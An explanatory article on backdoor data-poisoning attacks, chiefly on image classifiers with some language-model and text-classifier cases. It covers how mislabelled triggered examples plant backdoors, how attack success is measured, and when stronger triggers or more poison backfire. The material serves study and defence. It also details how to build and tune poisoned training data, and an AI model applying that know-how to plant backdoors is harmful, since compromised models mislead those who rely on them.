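# When Data Poisoning Backfires on the Attacker

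## Poisoned training data, triggers and measures of success

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The first known case dates from 2006 and misled a program that generates signatures of computer worms, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. Otherwise the model works as usual. Using more poisoned examples or a more obvious trigger often makes a backdoor more reliable, but under some conditions it makes the attack less effective.

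*Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which training on a more visible trigger produced a backdoor that a faint trigger could not reliably activate. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and trucks. They added a square patch to 5% of the training images, then tested the backdoor with a faint patch, at an opacity of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the training patch had an opacity of 0.3, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 88.95% of the test images. When the training patch was fully opaque, the rate fell to 9.90%, about what one would expect on a ten-class problem with no backdoor. The second model had still learned to respond to the patch, and gave the attacker's answer 99.98%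 of the time when the test patch was also fully opaque.

### How a false label plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in an image and puts out a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training means finding weights that fit a set of labelled examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the task as

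$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $S$ training images, $z_i$ is its label, and $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01.

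Nobody can solve this minimisation exactly for a large network, so training goes in small steps. On each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An example that the model already labels correctly and confidently has a loss near zero and hardly changes the weights, while one that it labels confidently but wrongly changes them a lot.

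The loss depends on the labels in the training set, correct or not, and the attacker exploits this. Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a truck, puts a patch in the corner and labels it "airplane". Early in training the model gives "airplane" a low probability for this image, so the loss is high. The weights could change in two ways to lower it. They could make the model classify trucks in general as airplanes, but CIFAR-10 has some 5,000 training photographs of trucks, nearly all with the right label, and the loss on those would go up. Or they could make the patch count as evidence for "airplane", which wouldn't raise the loss on clean images because none of them has the patch. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives essentially this explanation. The trigger is the only thing that connects the mislabelled images with their label, and it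 is easy to learn, so the model comes to rely on it heavily.

### A patch backdoor, step by step

Gu and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind, and their simplest version uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started with an ordinary small network that classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. An attacker might want the network to classify a 1 as a 5 whenever the trigger is present.

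The trigger is a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image. Gu and colleagues first checked that this corner is dark in every original image, so that no clean image could set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker copies some training images of a 1, brightens the corner pixel in each copy, labels the copies "5" and adds them to the training set. The originals stay in the set with their true labels. The network is then trained on the enlarged set, with no change to its design. The trained network still classifies a new handwritten 1 as a 1, but it classifies the same image as a 5 when the corner pixel is bright.

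Gu and colleagues tested this attack on all 90 ordered pairs of source and target digits. The trained models failed to output the attacker's chosen digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images, with the highest failure rate for the pair 1 to 5. On ordinary images, their error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the network trained on clean data, and for some pairs it was slightly below. In a harder variant, where the attacker wanted every triggered digit classified as the next digit up, the attack still worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Some filters in the first layer of that network were dedicated to detecting the trigger.

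The same attack worked on photographs of US traffic signs. With a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

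In these experiments the attacker also ran the training, and for some digit pairs Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size before training converged. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset can't make those adjustments. But Goldblum and colleagues point to work by Chen and others, also from 2017, in which backdoors worked without any control over training and with far fewer poisoned examples.

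Some poisoning attacks aim to make a model useless rather than to plant a backdoor. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and it degrades the model on all inputs. For example, an attacker might add spam full of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data. Routine accuracy checks, which backdoors are designed to pass, usually reveal this kind of poisoning.

A backdoor does not strictly need false labels. In correct-label poisoning (called "clean-label" in the literature), the attacker puts the trigger on images that belong to the target class, such as a patch on an airplane that keeps the label "airplane". The model can learn to classify such an image from its content, so it is less likely to rely on the patch. This is consistent with NIST's remark that these attacks typically need more poisoned samples. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method that addresses this problem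 by first distorting the image to make its content harder to learn.

### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 200 test images carry the patch and the model calls 178 of them airplanes, the rate is 89%. The formula in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) leaves out images that already belong to the target class, since classifying them correctly does nothing for the attacker. If those images are included, a model with no backdoor scores about 10% on a problem with ten equal classes. Lin and colleagues seem to have included them, since they report 9.8% on handwritten digits even when the training trigger had zero opacity. The 9.90% in their CIFAR-10 experiment should therefore be read as complete failure.

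Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the model correctly labels 930 of 1,000 such test images, its clean accuracy is 93%.

For language models, clean accuracy can mean something weaker. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They define clean accuracy as the share of outputs generated without the trigger in which the model does not switch. A model could score perfectly on this measure and still write worse English than it did before the poisoning.

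Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. For example, when the trigger for an image backdoor is a yellow patch, a tester might put a green patch on 50 images. If the model treats 45 of them as it would without the patch, near-trigger accuracy is 90%. A low value means that the backdoor also activates on patterns the attacker didn't choose, which makes it more likely that somebody will discover it by accident.

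Some attacks have effects that vary in degree, which a yes-or-no count does not capture. For a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each successive piece of text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

### Dose, and why more of it should help

An attacker can increase the dose of poison by adding poisoned examples or by making the trigger stronger in each one.

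The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set. If an attacker adds 6,000 poisoned copies to the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the count is 6,000 and the rate is 9.1% of the enlarged set (some papers would divide by the original 60,000 and write 10%). The same count can give very different rates. Souly and colleagues put the same 250 poisoned documents into the training data of language models of different sizes. The larger models were trained on more text, so those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both, so in this setting the count, not the rate, predicted success.

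Trigger strength is the size of the change a trigger makes to an input. It can be measured as the width of a patch, the amplitude of a wave pattern laid over the whole image, or the opacity of a patch. At opacity $a$, each pixel under the patch becomes $(1-a)$ times its original value plus $a$ times the patch's value. A white patch (255) over a grey pixel (100) gives 131 at opacity 0.2, which is easy to overlook, and 255 at opacity 1.

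The training trigger strength is the strength of the trigger on the poisoned training examples, and the test trigger strength is its strength on the inputs where the attacker later tries the backdoor. The two can differ, because the attacker chooses the training strength freely while the test strength often depends on circumstances. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, give the example of a sticker on a stop sign, which can only be so big, and Lin and colleagues add image compression, lighting and distance. A weaker test trigger generally makes the attack less successful. *A4O* (2025) divided the test trigger strength by larger and larger whole numbers without changing the model, and the attack success rate fell as the trigger got weaker.

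An attack should succeed more often with more poisoned examples, because more of the total loss then depends on learning the trigger. A clearer trigger should also help, because training should pick it up sooner and more reliably. There is evidence for both. Gu and colleagues found on MNIST that the error on triggered images fell as the share of poisoned images rose. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of image triggers, found that a higher poison rate could drastically improve the success of a small trigger but made almost no difference to a large one. Trigger size affected success more than poison rate did.

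*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) comes close to making it true by definition that more poisoned examples make an attack more successful. With no poisoned examples, the trigger must work poorly, or the model was already compromised. With the attacker's full set, it must work well, or the attack is ineffective. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that success rises somewhere between those two amounts, not that it rises throughout or keeps rising if the attacker adds still more.

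The argument from clarity is also incomplete. A fully opaque patch is easier to learn than a faint one, but the attacker needs a model that reacts to the patch as it will appear at test time. Lin and colleagues note that most earlier work used the same trigger in training and testing and assumed a perfect match was best, so researchers rarely considered using a stronger trigger in training.

Gu and colleagues formally define two goals for the attacker. On triggered inputs, the model must give the attacker's answer where an honestly trained model would not. Its accuracy on the user's own validation data, which the attacker does not see, must also meet the user's required level, or the user will reject the model. These goals can conflict. In their MNIST experiments, a larger share of poisoned images made the attack more reliable but also raised the error on ordinary images. Flynn and colleagues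 varied the strength of the training trigger instead. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, using a 2×2-pixel trigger in the corner and keeping the test trigger strength fixed. As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy improved, while attack success rose to a peak and then declined.

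## When a fall in attack success counts as backfiring

Backfiring is a fall in the attacker's own measure of success caused by a larger dose. The curve that Flynn and colleagues measured, which rises to a peak and then declines, is a clear example. A fall does not count as backfiring if it comes from chance or from something else that changed along with the dose, and published results contain examples of both.

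Let $S(d)$ be the attack success rate at dose $d$, with everything else held fixed. Lin and colleagues did this by changing one property of the trigger at a time. Let $S_0$ be the rate at which a model trained without poison gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. If the dose is a count or a rate, $S_0$ is $S(0)$. If the dose is trigger strength, $S_0$ and $S(0)$ can differ, because at zero strength the training set still contains the false labels but no trigger.

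### Four kinds of backfiring

In the simplest case, success peaks at some dose $d^*$ above zero and is lower at larger doses, so $S(d) < S(d^*)$ for $d > d^*$. The attack may still be dangerous past the peak. For example, an attacker whose success drops from 95% to 80% has used too much poison but still succeeds more than often enough to do harm.

The outcome is worse for the attacker when $S(d) < S_0$, because leaving the data alone would have worked better. In the linear model that Flynn and colleagues analyse, $S(d)$ peaks but doesn't fall below $S_0$. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, its influence on the learned weights shrinks towards zero as the training trigger gets very strong, but doesn't change sign. With plentiful data, the model approaches one trained on the clean examples alone, so the attacker loses only what the poison had gained.

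Sometimes a larger dose reduces attack success only when a defence is in place. Let $S_D(d)$ be the success rate at dose $d$ after the defender applies a defence $D$, such as a filter on the training data. In this case, raising the dose from $d_1$ to $d_2$ maintains or increases success without the defence, but $S_D(d_2) < S_D(d_1)$. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give a reason to expect this: the more poisoned texts a dataset contains, the more likely a person checking it by hand is to notice them. Whether a dose backfires in this sense always depends on the defence, so one that backfires against one filter may not backfire against another.

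Finally, success can hold while the model gets so much worse at its ordinary work that nobody would use it. Gu and colleagues required a backdoored model to meet the user's accuracy level, which gives a joint measure of success. If $A(d)$ is clean accuracy and $A_{\min}$ is the level the user requires, then

$$J(d) = \begin{cases} S(d) & \text{if } A(d) \ge A_{\min} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

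The attack backfires when $J$ falls even though $S$ does not. *Parasite* (2025) comes close to a real example, with a backdoor in a diffusion model, a type of image generator. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack worked and barely affected ordinary images. It kept working at higher rates, but at 45% image quality degraded badly and the model sometimes produced no image.

The joint verdict depends on where the user sets $A_{\min}$. For two of the attacks on object detectors compared in *BadDet+* (2026), a higher poison rate raised attack success but lowered detection accuracy on ordinary images. That result would count as a gain for the attacker under a lenient $A_{\min}$ and as a failure under a strict one.

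The invented figures below show why one column of success rates can't settle the matter. The user requires a clean accuracy of 90%.

| Attack | Success, no poison | Success, small dose | Success, large dose | Success under a defence, small → large dose | Clean accuracy, small → large dose | How the large dose backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 90% | 60% | 50% → 50% | 93% → 93% | Success declines past a peak |
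| Q | 30% | 25% | 12% | 10% → 10% | 93% → 93% | Success is below the level without poison |
| R | 10% | 90% | 98% | 80% → 15% | 93% → 93% | Success falls only under the defence |
| T | 10% | 90% | 98% | 80% → 80% | 93% → 61% | The user rejects the model |

A tester who measured success only without a defence would count R and T as improvements. P and Q both lose success at the large dose, but P's success is still 50 points higher than with no poison, while Q's is 18 points lower. One attack can meet several of these descriptions. If the large dose had cut P's success to 5%, P would be both past its peak and below its unpoisoned level.

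### Ceilings, thresholds and shrinking gains

Many dose curves flatten without turning down. Kirci and Gursoy tested a correct-label attack on text classifiers by rewriting some of the training texts in a Biblical style, which served as the trigger. They tried seven poison rates from 0.5% to 10%. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, success was close to 100% at a rate of 1% or 2%, so more poison could raise it almost no further. On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and HateSpeech, a set of online comments, the curves began to flatten past 5% but still rose. Clean accuracy stayed around 90% throughout. None of these curves counts as backfiring, at least up to 10% and with no defence in place.

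An attack's success rate can level off below 100%, and at a low poison rate. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the success of an attack on an object detector levelled off once the poison rate passed 0.9%, and detection on ordinary scenes remained stable. After success levels off, the measured rate will still vary slightly from one poison rate to the next, so about half of the changes may be decreases. A tester should compare any decrease with the usual variation between training runs before treating it as a real fall.

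At the other end of the curve, there may be a threshold dose below which the model learns nothing useful about the trigger. On HateSpeech, the attack never succeeded at the lowest rate, 0.5% (about 39 of 7,703 training texts), but succeeded about 60% of the time at 10%. The threshold can be very high. *BadDet+* includes an older attack that worked only on certain detectors and only at poison rates above 50%. Lin and colleagues label the corresponding region of their results "not converged". Low success below a threshold is the opposite of backfiring, because the attacker needs more poison.

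A falling gain per sample is also easy to mistake for backfiring, which happens only when adding poisoned samples lowers the success rate. Suppose 100 poisoned images give a success rate of 60%, 200 give 80% and 400 give 90%. The average gain falls from 0.6 percentage points per image to 0.4 and then to 0.225. The marginal gain falls faster, from 0.2 points per image in the second hundred to 0.05 in the last two hundred. An attacker who pays for every image might reasonably stop at 100, but the attack hasn't backfired because the marginal gain is still positive.

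### What a fair test holds fixed

An experiment on whether a stronger training trigger backfires should keep the test trigger the same. Many experiments use one strength for both, so strengthening the training trigger also strengthens the test trigger, which raises success on its own and can hide a loss. In *Checkerboard* (2026), with 520 poisoned images and equal strengths in training and testing, success rose from 50.34% at a strength of 12/255 to 83.76% at 16/255, a gain of 33 points. With the test trigger fixed at 24/255, the same increase in training strength raised success from 89.21% to 98.14%, a gain of 9 points. Much of the 33-point gain therefore came from the stronger test trigger, although the second comparison may understate the effect of training because success was so near its maximum.

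Dataset size is harder to control, because adding poisoned examples must either enlarge the training set or displace clean examples. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) removed a clean image from the target class for each poisoned image they added to it, and left the unaltered original in its own class. This kept every class at its original size but left fewer genuine images of the target class, and validation accuracy fell steadily as the poison rate rose. Adding poison without removing clean images avoids that loss but makes the training set larger. A fall in attack success is therefore more convincing evidence of backfiring if it appears under both designs than if it appears under only one.

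Papers also define the poison rate differently. Truong and colleagues define it as the share of the target class that they replaced, so their 10% rate for the class "daisy" means 71 of 710 images, or about 1.8% of the training set. Kirci and Gursoy divide by the whole training set, so their 10% is a much larger share of the training data.

The number of training steps changes with dataset size unless the tester fixes it, and researchers usually fix the number of passes through the data instead. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, one pass takes 391 steps. If an attacker adds 5,000 images, each pass takes 430 steps, which adds 3,900 steps over 100 passes. Longer training could change both the backdoor and the clean accuracy, whatever the added images contain. The number of poisoned examples in each batch is another variable that can matter for language models.

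Training results also depend on chance, because the starting weights, the order of the examples and the choice of examples to poison are random. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, and a fair test repeats each dose with several seeds. Truong and colleagues drew new random splits of the data and new poisoned samples for every run. Flynn and colleagues averaged their ResNet-18 curves over 25 runs.

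A large test set does not replace these repetitions. If one model gives the attacker's answer on 90% of 9,000 triggered images, the sampling error for that model is only about 0.3 percentage points, but another model trained on the same data with a different seed might score 80%.

Some of Kirci and Gursoy's results show how badly one run can mislead. When they poisoned randomly chosen texts in SST2 with a fixed phrase as the trigger, the attack on RoBERTa, a standard language model, had a success rate of exactly 0%. But clean accuracy was only 49.9%, compared with 92.2% for the unpoisoned model. SST2 is a two-way task, so giving every sentence the same answer would score about as well. This looks like a training run that collapsed, though in the middle of a dose curve it would look like extreme backfiring.

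Truong and colleagues had a similar surprise when they raised the opacity of a trigger that covers the whole image. At full opacity, attack success in one series was 0%. But a fully opaque overlay hides the picture beneath it, so every triggered test image was identical and attack success could only be 0% or 100%. Truong and colleagues attributed the zero to this and to noise at the point where training happened to stop.

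### Chance level and worst-case success

A success rate means little without $S_0$, which can be far from zero. For example, if a model on a ten-class problem misclassifies 7% of images, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, $S_0$ is about 10% when the test includes images of the target class and about 0.8% when it leaves them out.

Some triggers push a model towards the attacker's answer even when it has no backdoor. *BackWeak* (2025) reports an existing trigger that succeeded more than 70% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in text classifiers trained on clean data. When texts were rewritten in a particular style, such as poetry or the language of the Bible, the classifiers gave the attacker's label 79% to 91% of the time. With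 unusual sentence structures as the trigger, they did so 4% to 48% of the time. Rewriting had made some texts unlike anything in the training data, and it had changed the meaning of others so that the attacker's label was correct.

Shen and colleagues propose to report the difference between the poisoned and the clean model:

$$\text{ASRD} = \left| S(d) - S_0 \right|$$

With the sentence-structure trigger on SST2, the attack success rate was 98.18% on a poisoned BERT model (RoBERTa's predecessor) and 25.46% on a clean one, a difference of 72.72 points. With the poetry trigger on a hate-speech dataset, the rates were 90.04% and 88.55%, so the poison contributed only about 1.5 points. The difference measures the poison's effect better than the raw rate does, but its absolute value, the ASRD, is poorly suited to studying backfiring because it doesn't show whether the poison helped or hurt the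 attack. If $S_0$ is 30%, a dose that raises success to 50% and a dose that cuts it to 10% both have an ASRD of 20 points. The signed difference, $S(d) - S_0$, is +20 points for the first dose and −20 for the second.

Whether an attack has backfired can also depend on how the attacker measures success when the strength of the test trigger varies, as it does with lighting or image compression. The attacker may care about average success over the likely test strengths or about success at the worst of them, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a weak training trigger gives success rates of 70%, 80% and 85% at three test strengths, and a strong one gives 40%, 99% and 100%. The average rises slightly, from 78.3% to 79.7%, while the worst case falls from 70% to 40%. The stronger trigger has backfired only for an attacker who needs the backdoor to work under poor conditions. Worst-case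 success can be very low. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Lin and colleagues, the best single training opacity had a worst case of 10.61% over the range of test opacities, barely above chance.

### A worked example from 2021

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) is an older benchmark with two series of results that seem to show backfiring. Its success rates don't describe current attacks, but the paper gives enough detail to check both series.

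The convex-polytope attack targets one particular image, such as a photo of a frog, and uses no trigger. It slightly alters several training images of another class, such as ships, so that the frog falls among them in the network's internal representation. A model trained on the altered images tends to label the frog "ship", and the attack's success rate is the share of trials in which it does. The clean-label backdoor is a correct-label attack that uses a small patch as its trigger. The success rates below are percentages, each with the standard error from the paper.

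| Poisoned images | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | 100 ± 7.07 | 100 ± 7.07 | 98 ± 7.07 | 88 ± 4.60 | 82 ± 5.43 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.88 ± 7.00 | 4.08 ± 7.14 | 2.00 ± 7.07 | 9.80 ± 7.00 | 3.92 ± 7.00 |

The standard errors reveal how many trials lie behind each figure. Schwarzschild and colleagues compute them as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

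where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $N$ the number of trials. When there are very few successes or failures, they set $\hat p$ to 1/2, which gives the largest possible error. An error of 7.07 points at a success rate of 100% therefore means $0.5/\sqrt{N} = 0.0707$, so $N$ is 50. The figure for 100 poisoned images agrees, since $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18/50}$ is 0.0543. The main text describes 100 trials per experiment, but these series evidently had about half as many.

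The convex-polytope attack thus succeeded in 50 of 50 trials with 5 poisoned images and in 41 of 50 with 100. If the number of poisoned images made no difference, the nine failures would be spread at random over the 100 trials. The probability that all nine land in the second group is

$$\frac{\binom{50}{9}}{\binom{100}{9}} \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.0026 if one counts the equally extreme case in which they all land in the first. (This is Fisher's exact test.) Chance is a poor explanation. The test slightly overstates the evidence, because the trials draw on only ten pre-trained models and are not fully independent, but the series keeps falling, to 76% with 200 poisoned images and 26% with 500. Single steps are much less certain. The drop from 98% to 88%, or from 49 successes to 44, has a p-value of about 0.11.

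The same arithmetic turns the clean-label series into 3 successes in 51 trials, then 2 in 49, 1 in 50, 5 in 51 and 2 in 51. The apparent decline over the first three doses is a drop of one success at a time. Overall, the attack succeeded 13 times in 252 trials, or 5.2%. At a constant rate of 5.2%, 50 trials would produce 2.6 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so counts between 1 and 5 are unremarkable. Even the widest gap, between 1 in 50 and 5 in 51, has a p-value of about 0.20, so the variation can be put down to chance. At higher doses, success was still 4% with 200 poisoned images but rose to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500, which is the pattern a threshold would produce.

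The convex-polytope attack became less successful as the number of poisoned images rose, but the added poison may not have been the cause. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1% in this experiment, so the training set grew too, from 500 images with 5 poisoned to 10,000 with 100 poisoned. The number of clean images rose from 495 to 9,900. If the model still made ten passes through the data, as in the original set-up, the number of training steps also rose about twentyfold. Any of these changes could have weakened the attack.

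The paper includes a second pair of experiments that separates them better. The victim used a network pre-trained on other images and trained only its final layer, and the attacker knew the network. The training set again grew with the poison count in one version and stayed at 2,500 images in the other. Each figure is the convex-polytope attack's success over 100 trials, and the two versions share a starting point of 25 poisoned images.

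| Poisoned images | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set grows, 1% poisoned | 33% | 19% | 19% | 2% |
| Training set stays at 2,500 | 33% | 24% | 38% | 49% |

With 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 49% of the time when the training set had 2,500 images and 2% of the time when it had 25,000. The poison count was the same, so the extra clean images, or the extra training that came with them, must account for the difference. At a fixed dataset size, more poison helped the attack. The dip from 33% to 24% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). These results make dataset size a more likely cause of the fall from 100% to 82%, but they don't prove it, because that fall occurred in a different set-up.

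At the fixed size, the hidden-trigger backdoor, another attack in the benchmark, succeeded in 10%, 7%, 2% and 10% of trials as the number of poisoned images rose from 25 to 250. Taken alone, the drop from 10% to 2% has a p-value of about 0.03, and a researcher who had stopped at 100 images could have reported it as backfiring, but the rate was back to 10% at 250. A benchmark with several attacks and doses allows dozens of such comparisons, and a few will pass the usual 5% test by chance.

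## Stronger training triggers: what experiments show

A backdoor trained with one version of a trigger may not respond to another. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels. When the square stayed where it had been in training, the attack succeeded on 100% of test images. Moving it by two or three pixels reduced success to below 50%. With the square back in its original position, darkening the grey pixels from their training value of 128 made the attack much less successful, but brightening them made no difference. Mirroring each test image before classification, which moves the square to the other side, cut success to about 1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point.

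The brightness result hints at backfiring, since a trigger weaker than the one in training failed. But the researchers changed only the test trigger, so they couldn't tell whether a model trained on a darker square would have responded better to weak triggers. In March 2025, Lin and colleagues also varied the training trigger, and they did so for many kinds of trigger. In May 2026, Flynn and colleagues did the same for one trigger, repeating the experiment many times.

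### A grid of training and test strengths

The fall from 88.95% to 9.90% on CIFAR-10 comes from one column of results in a much larger study. Lin and colleagues took seven attacks and varied the strength of each. One attack adds a patch, which is either a plain square, whose opacity they varied, or one of three small pictures, whose width they varied. Another lays a cartoon or random noise over the whole image at low opacity. The other five add a wave pattern, reduce the number of colours, compress the image as a JPEG file, warp it slightly, or apply a photo filter. Counting variants, they tested 13 trigger configurations.

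The images came from four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, sorted into eight classes by whether the person was smiling, had an open mouth and wore heavy make-up). The poison rate was 10% for CelebA and 5% for the others. The experiments used a small network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the other three datasets.

For each trigger and dataset, they typically trained nine models, one per training strength, and tested each at nine trigger strengths, which gives a grid of 81 success rates. Each row of the grid is one trained model, and each column is one test strength. (Success rates that the paper quotes elsewhere for specific pairs of strengths match this reading of the grid.) A single row repeats the 2020 brightness test, with one model and many test triggers. A fair test for backfiring has to compare results within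 a column, where the test trigger stays fixed while the training trigger gets stronger.

Part of the grid for the square patch on CIFAR-10 looks like this:

| Training opacity | Test 0.2 | Test 0.4 | Test 0.6 | Test 0.8 | Test 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.29% | 19.51% | 22.90% | 24.89% | 25.89% |
| 0.3 | 88.95% | 99.82% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 64.81% | 99.48% | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
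| 0.5 | 42.71% | 99.27% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11.12% | 91.26% | 99.90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 10.36% | 53.78% | 99.28% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 9.90% | 15.68% | 84.39% | 99.53% | 99.98% |

At a test opacity of 0.2, attack success rises from 13.29% to 88.95% as the training opacity goes from 0.2 to 0.3. It then falls to 64.81% at 0.4, 42.71% at 0.5 and 11.12% at 0.6, and stays near 10% up to full opacity. That is chance level, so the attacker does no better or worse than with clean data. The 13.29% in the top row has a different cause. That training patch was too faint for the model to learn, and even a fully opaque test patch had little effect.

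There is no such fall in the last column, where the test patch is fully opaque and every model trained at an opacity of 0.3 or more succeeded at least 99.97% of the time. Across the full grid, success is at least 98.72% wherever the training opacity is 0.3 or more and the test opacity is at least as high as the training opacity. The fall therefore occurs only when the test trigger is weaker than the training trigger. A small gap does little harm, since the model trained at full opacity still succeeded 99.53% of the time at a test opacity of 0.8.

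A researcher who uses the same opacity in training and testing measures only the diagonal of the grid. Along that diagonal, success rises from 13.29% to 98.72% and then stays above 99%.

### Other images, triggers and networks

The grids give one number per cell and no measure of how much it varies between training runs. For weak triggers, the variation may be large. In their tests of defences, which seem to use the same set-up, Lin and colleagues list a success rate of only 11.75% for a square patch at opacity 0.3, while the grid has 98.72% for matched triggers at that opacity. In those tests, success rose to 67.66% at 0.4 and 95.07% at 0.5. They mention that results for weak triggers can fluctuate because training is unstable. The height of the peak and the opacity at which it occurs are therefore uncertain.

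The fall on the far side of the peak is much better established, because it recurs when other things change. At the same test opacity of 0.2, raising the training opacity from 0.2 to 1.0 cut success from 99.71% to 9.91% on MNIST, from 98.38% to 0.09% on GTSRB and from 100% to 29.93% on CelebA. (The end points probably differ because the target class makes up a different share of each test set.)

Lin and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at a 10% poison rate with eight network designs. These are the success rates for five of them, again at a test opacity of 0.2:

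| Network | Trained at 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.72% | 95.70% | 61.69% | 19.57% | 11.00% | 10.96% |
| VGG-16 | 24.58% | 64.79% | 45.12% | 20.64% | 14.56% | 10.67% |
| MobileNet V2 | 99.77% | 89.97% | 62.59% | 22.08% | 15.33% | 10.38% |
| T2T-ViT | 51.26% | 79.81% | 64.66% | 39.57% | 18.02% | 10.19% |
| SimpleViT | 99.84% | 99.26% | 93.95% | 94.39% | 89.68% | 70.24% |

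With twice as much poison, the ResNet-18 learned the faintest patch fairly well, but success still fell sharply between 0.3 and 0.6. Seven of the eight networks ended near 10%. SimpleViT, a transformer-based image model, lost far less. Lin and colleagues attributed this to its much larger size, but they did not test size separately, and SimpleViT also differs from the other networks in other ways.

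Most of the other triggers behave like the square patch. The next table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate. Each row uses one fairly weak test trigger to compare a model trained at that strength with a model trained at the strongest setting in the grid.

| Trigger | Test strength | Success, trained at the same strength | Success, trained at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
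| Cartoon overlay | opacity 0.1 | 89.85% | 10.19% (opacity 0.3) |
| Noise overlay | opacity 0.1 | 88.31% | 10.72% (opacity 0.3) |
| Wave pattern | amplitude 10 | 66.28% | 19.77% (amplitude 20) |
| Fewer colours | colour depth 3 | 85.77% | 9.86% (depth 0) |
| JPEG compression | quality 80 | 84.50% | 15.93% (quality 10) |
| Warping | 0.6 | 94.06% | 26.43% (2.0) |
| Picture of a bomb | 4 pixels wide | 72.16% | 15.10% (10 pixels) |

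Attacks using the wave pattern or the warping have some success even at the strongest training setting. This may be because that setting is only two to three times the test strength, compared with up to five times for the square patch.

### Where strength is a poor guide

A stronger test trigger normally helps the attacker, but a larger patch can be an exception. On CelebA, a model trained with a bomb-shaped patch 8 pixels wide gave the attacker's answer for 99.79% of images with a patch of that size. When the patch was 24 pixels wide, the rate was 34.11%, close to the roughly 28% that a failed attack scores on this dataset. Lin and colleagues explain that a small patch and a large one may have few pixels in common. They checked this with two more shapes, a white ring and a fan-shaped flower. When they trained on shapes 12 pixels wide and tested at 22 pixels, the attack succeeded 28.25% of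 the time with the ring and 98.96% with the flower.

A wider patch is thus partly a different pattern, not just a stronger version of the same one. This difference may cause some of the loss from training on large patches, so the opacity results are better evidence of backfiring than the size results. Raising the opacity doesn't always make a network react more often, though. EfficientNet-B0 learned the square patch at an opacity of 0.2 and reacted to it 99.97% of the time at 0.5, but only 62.04% of the time at full opacity.

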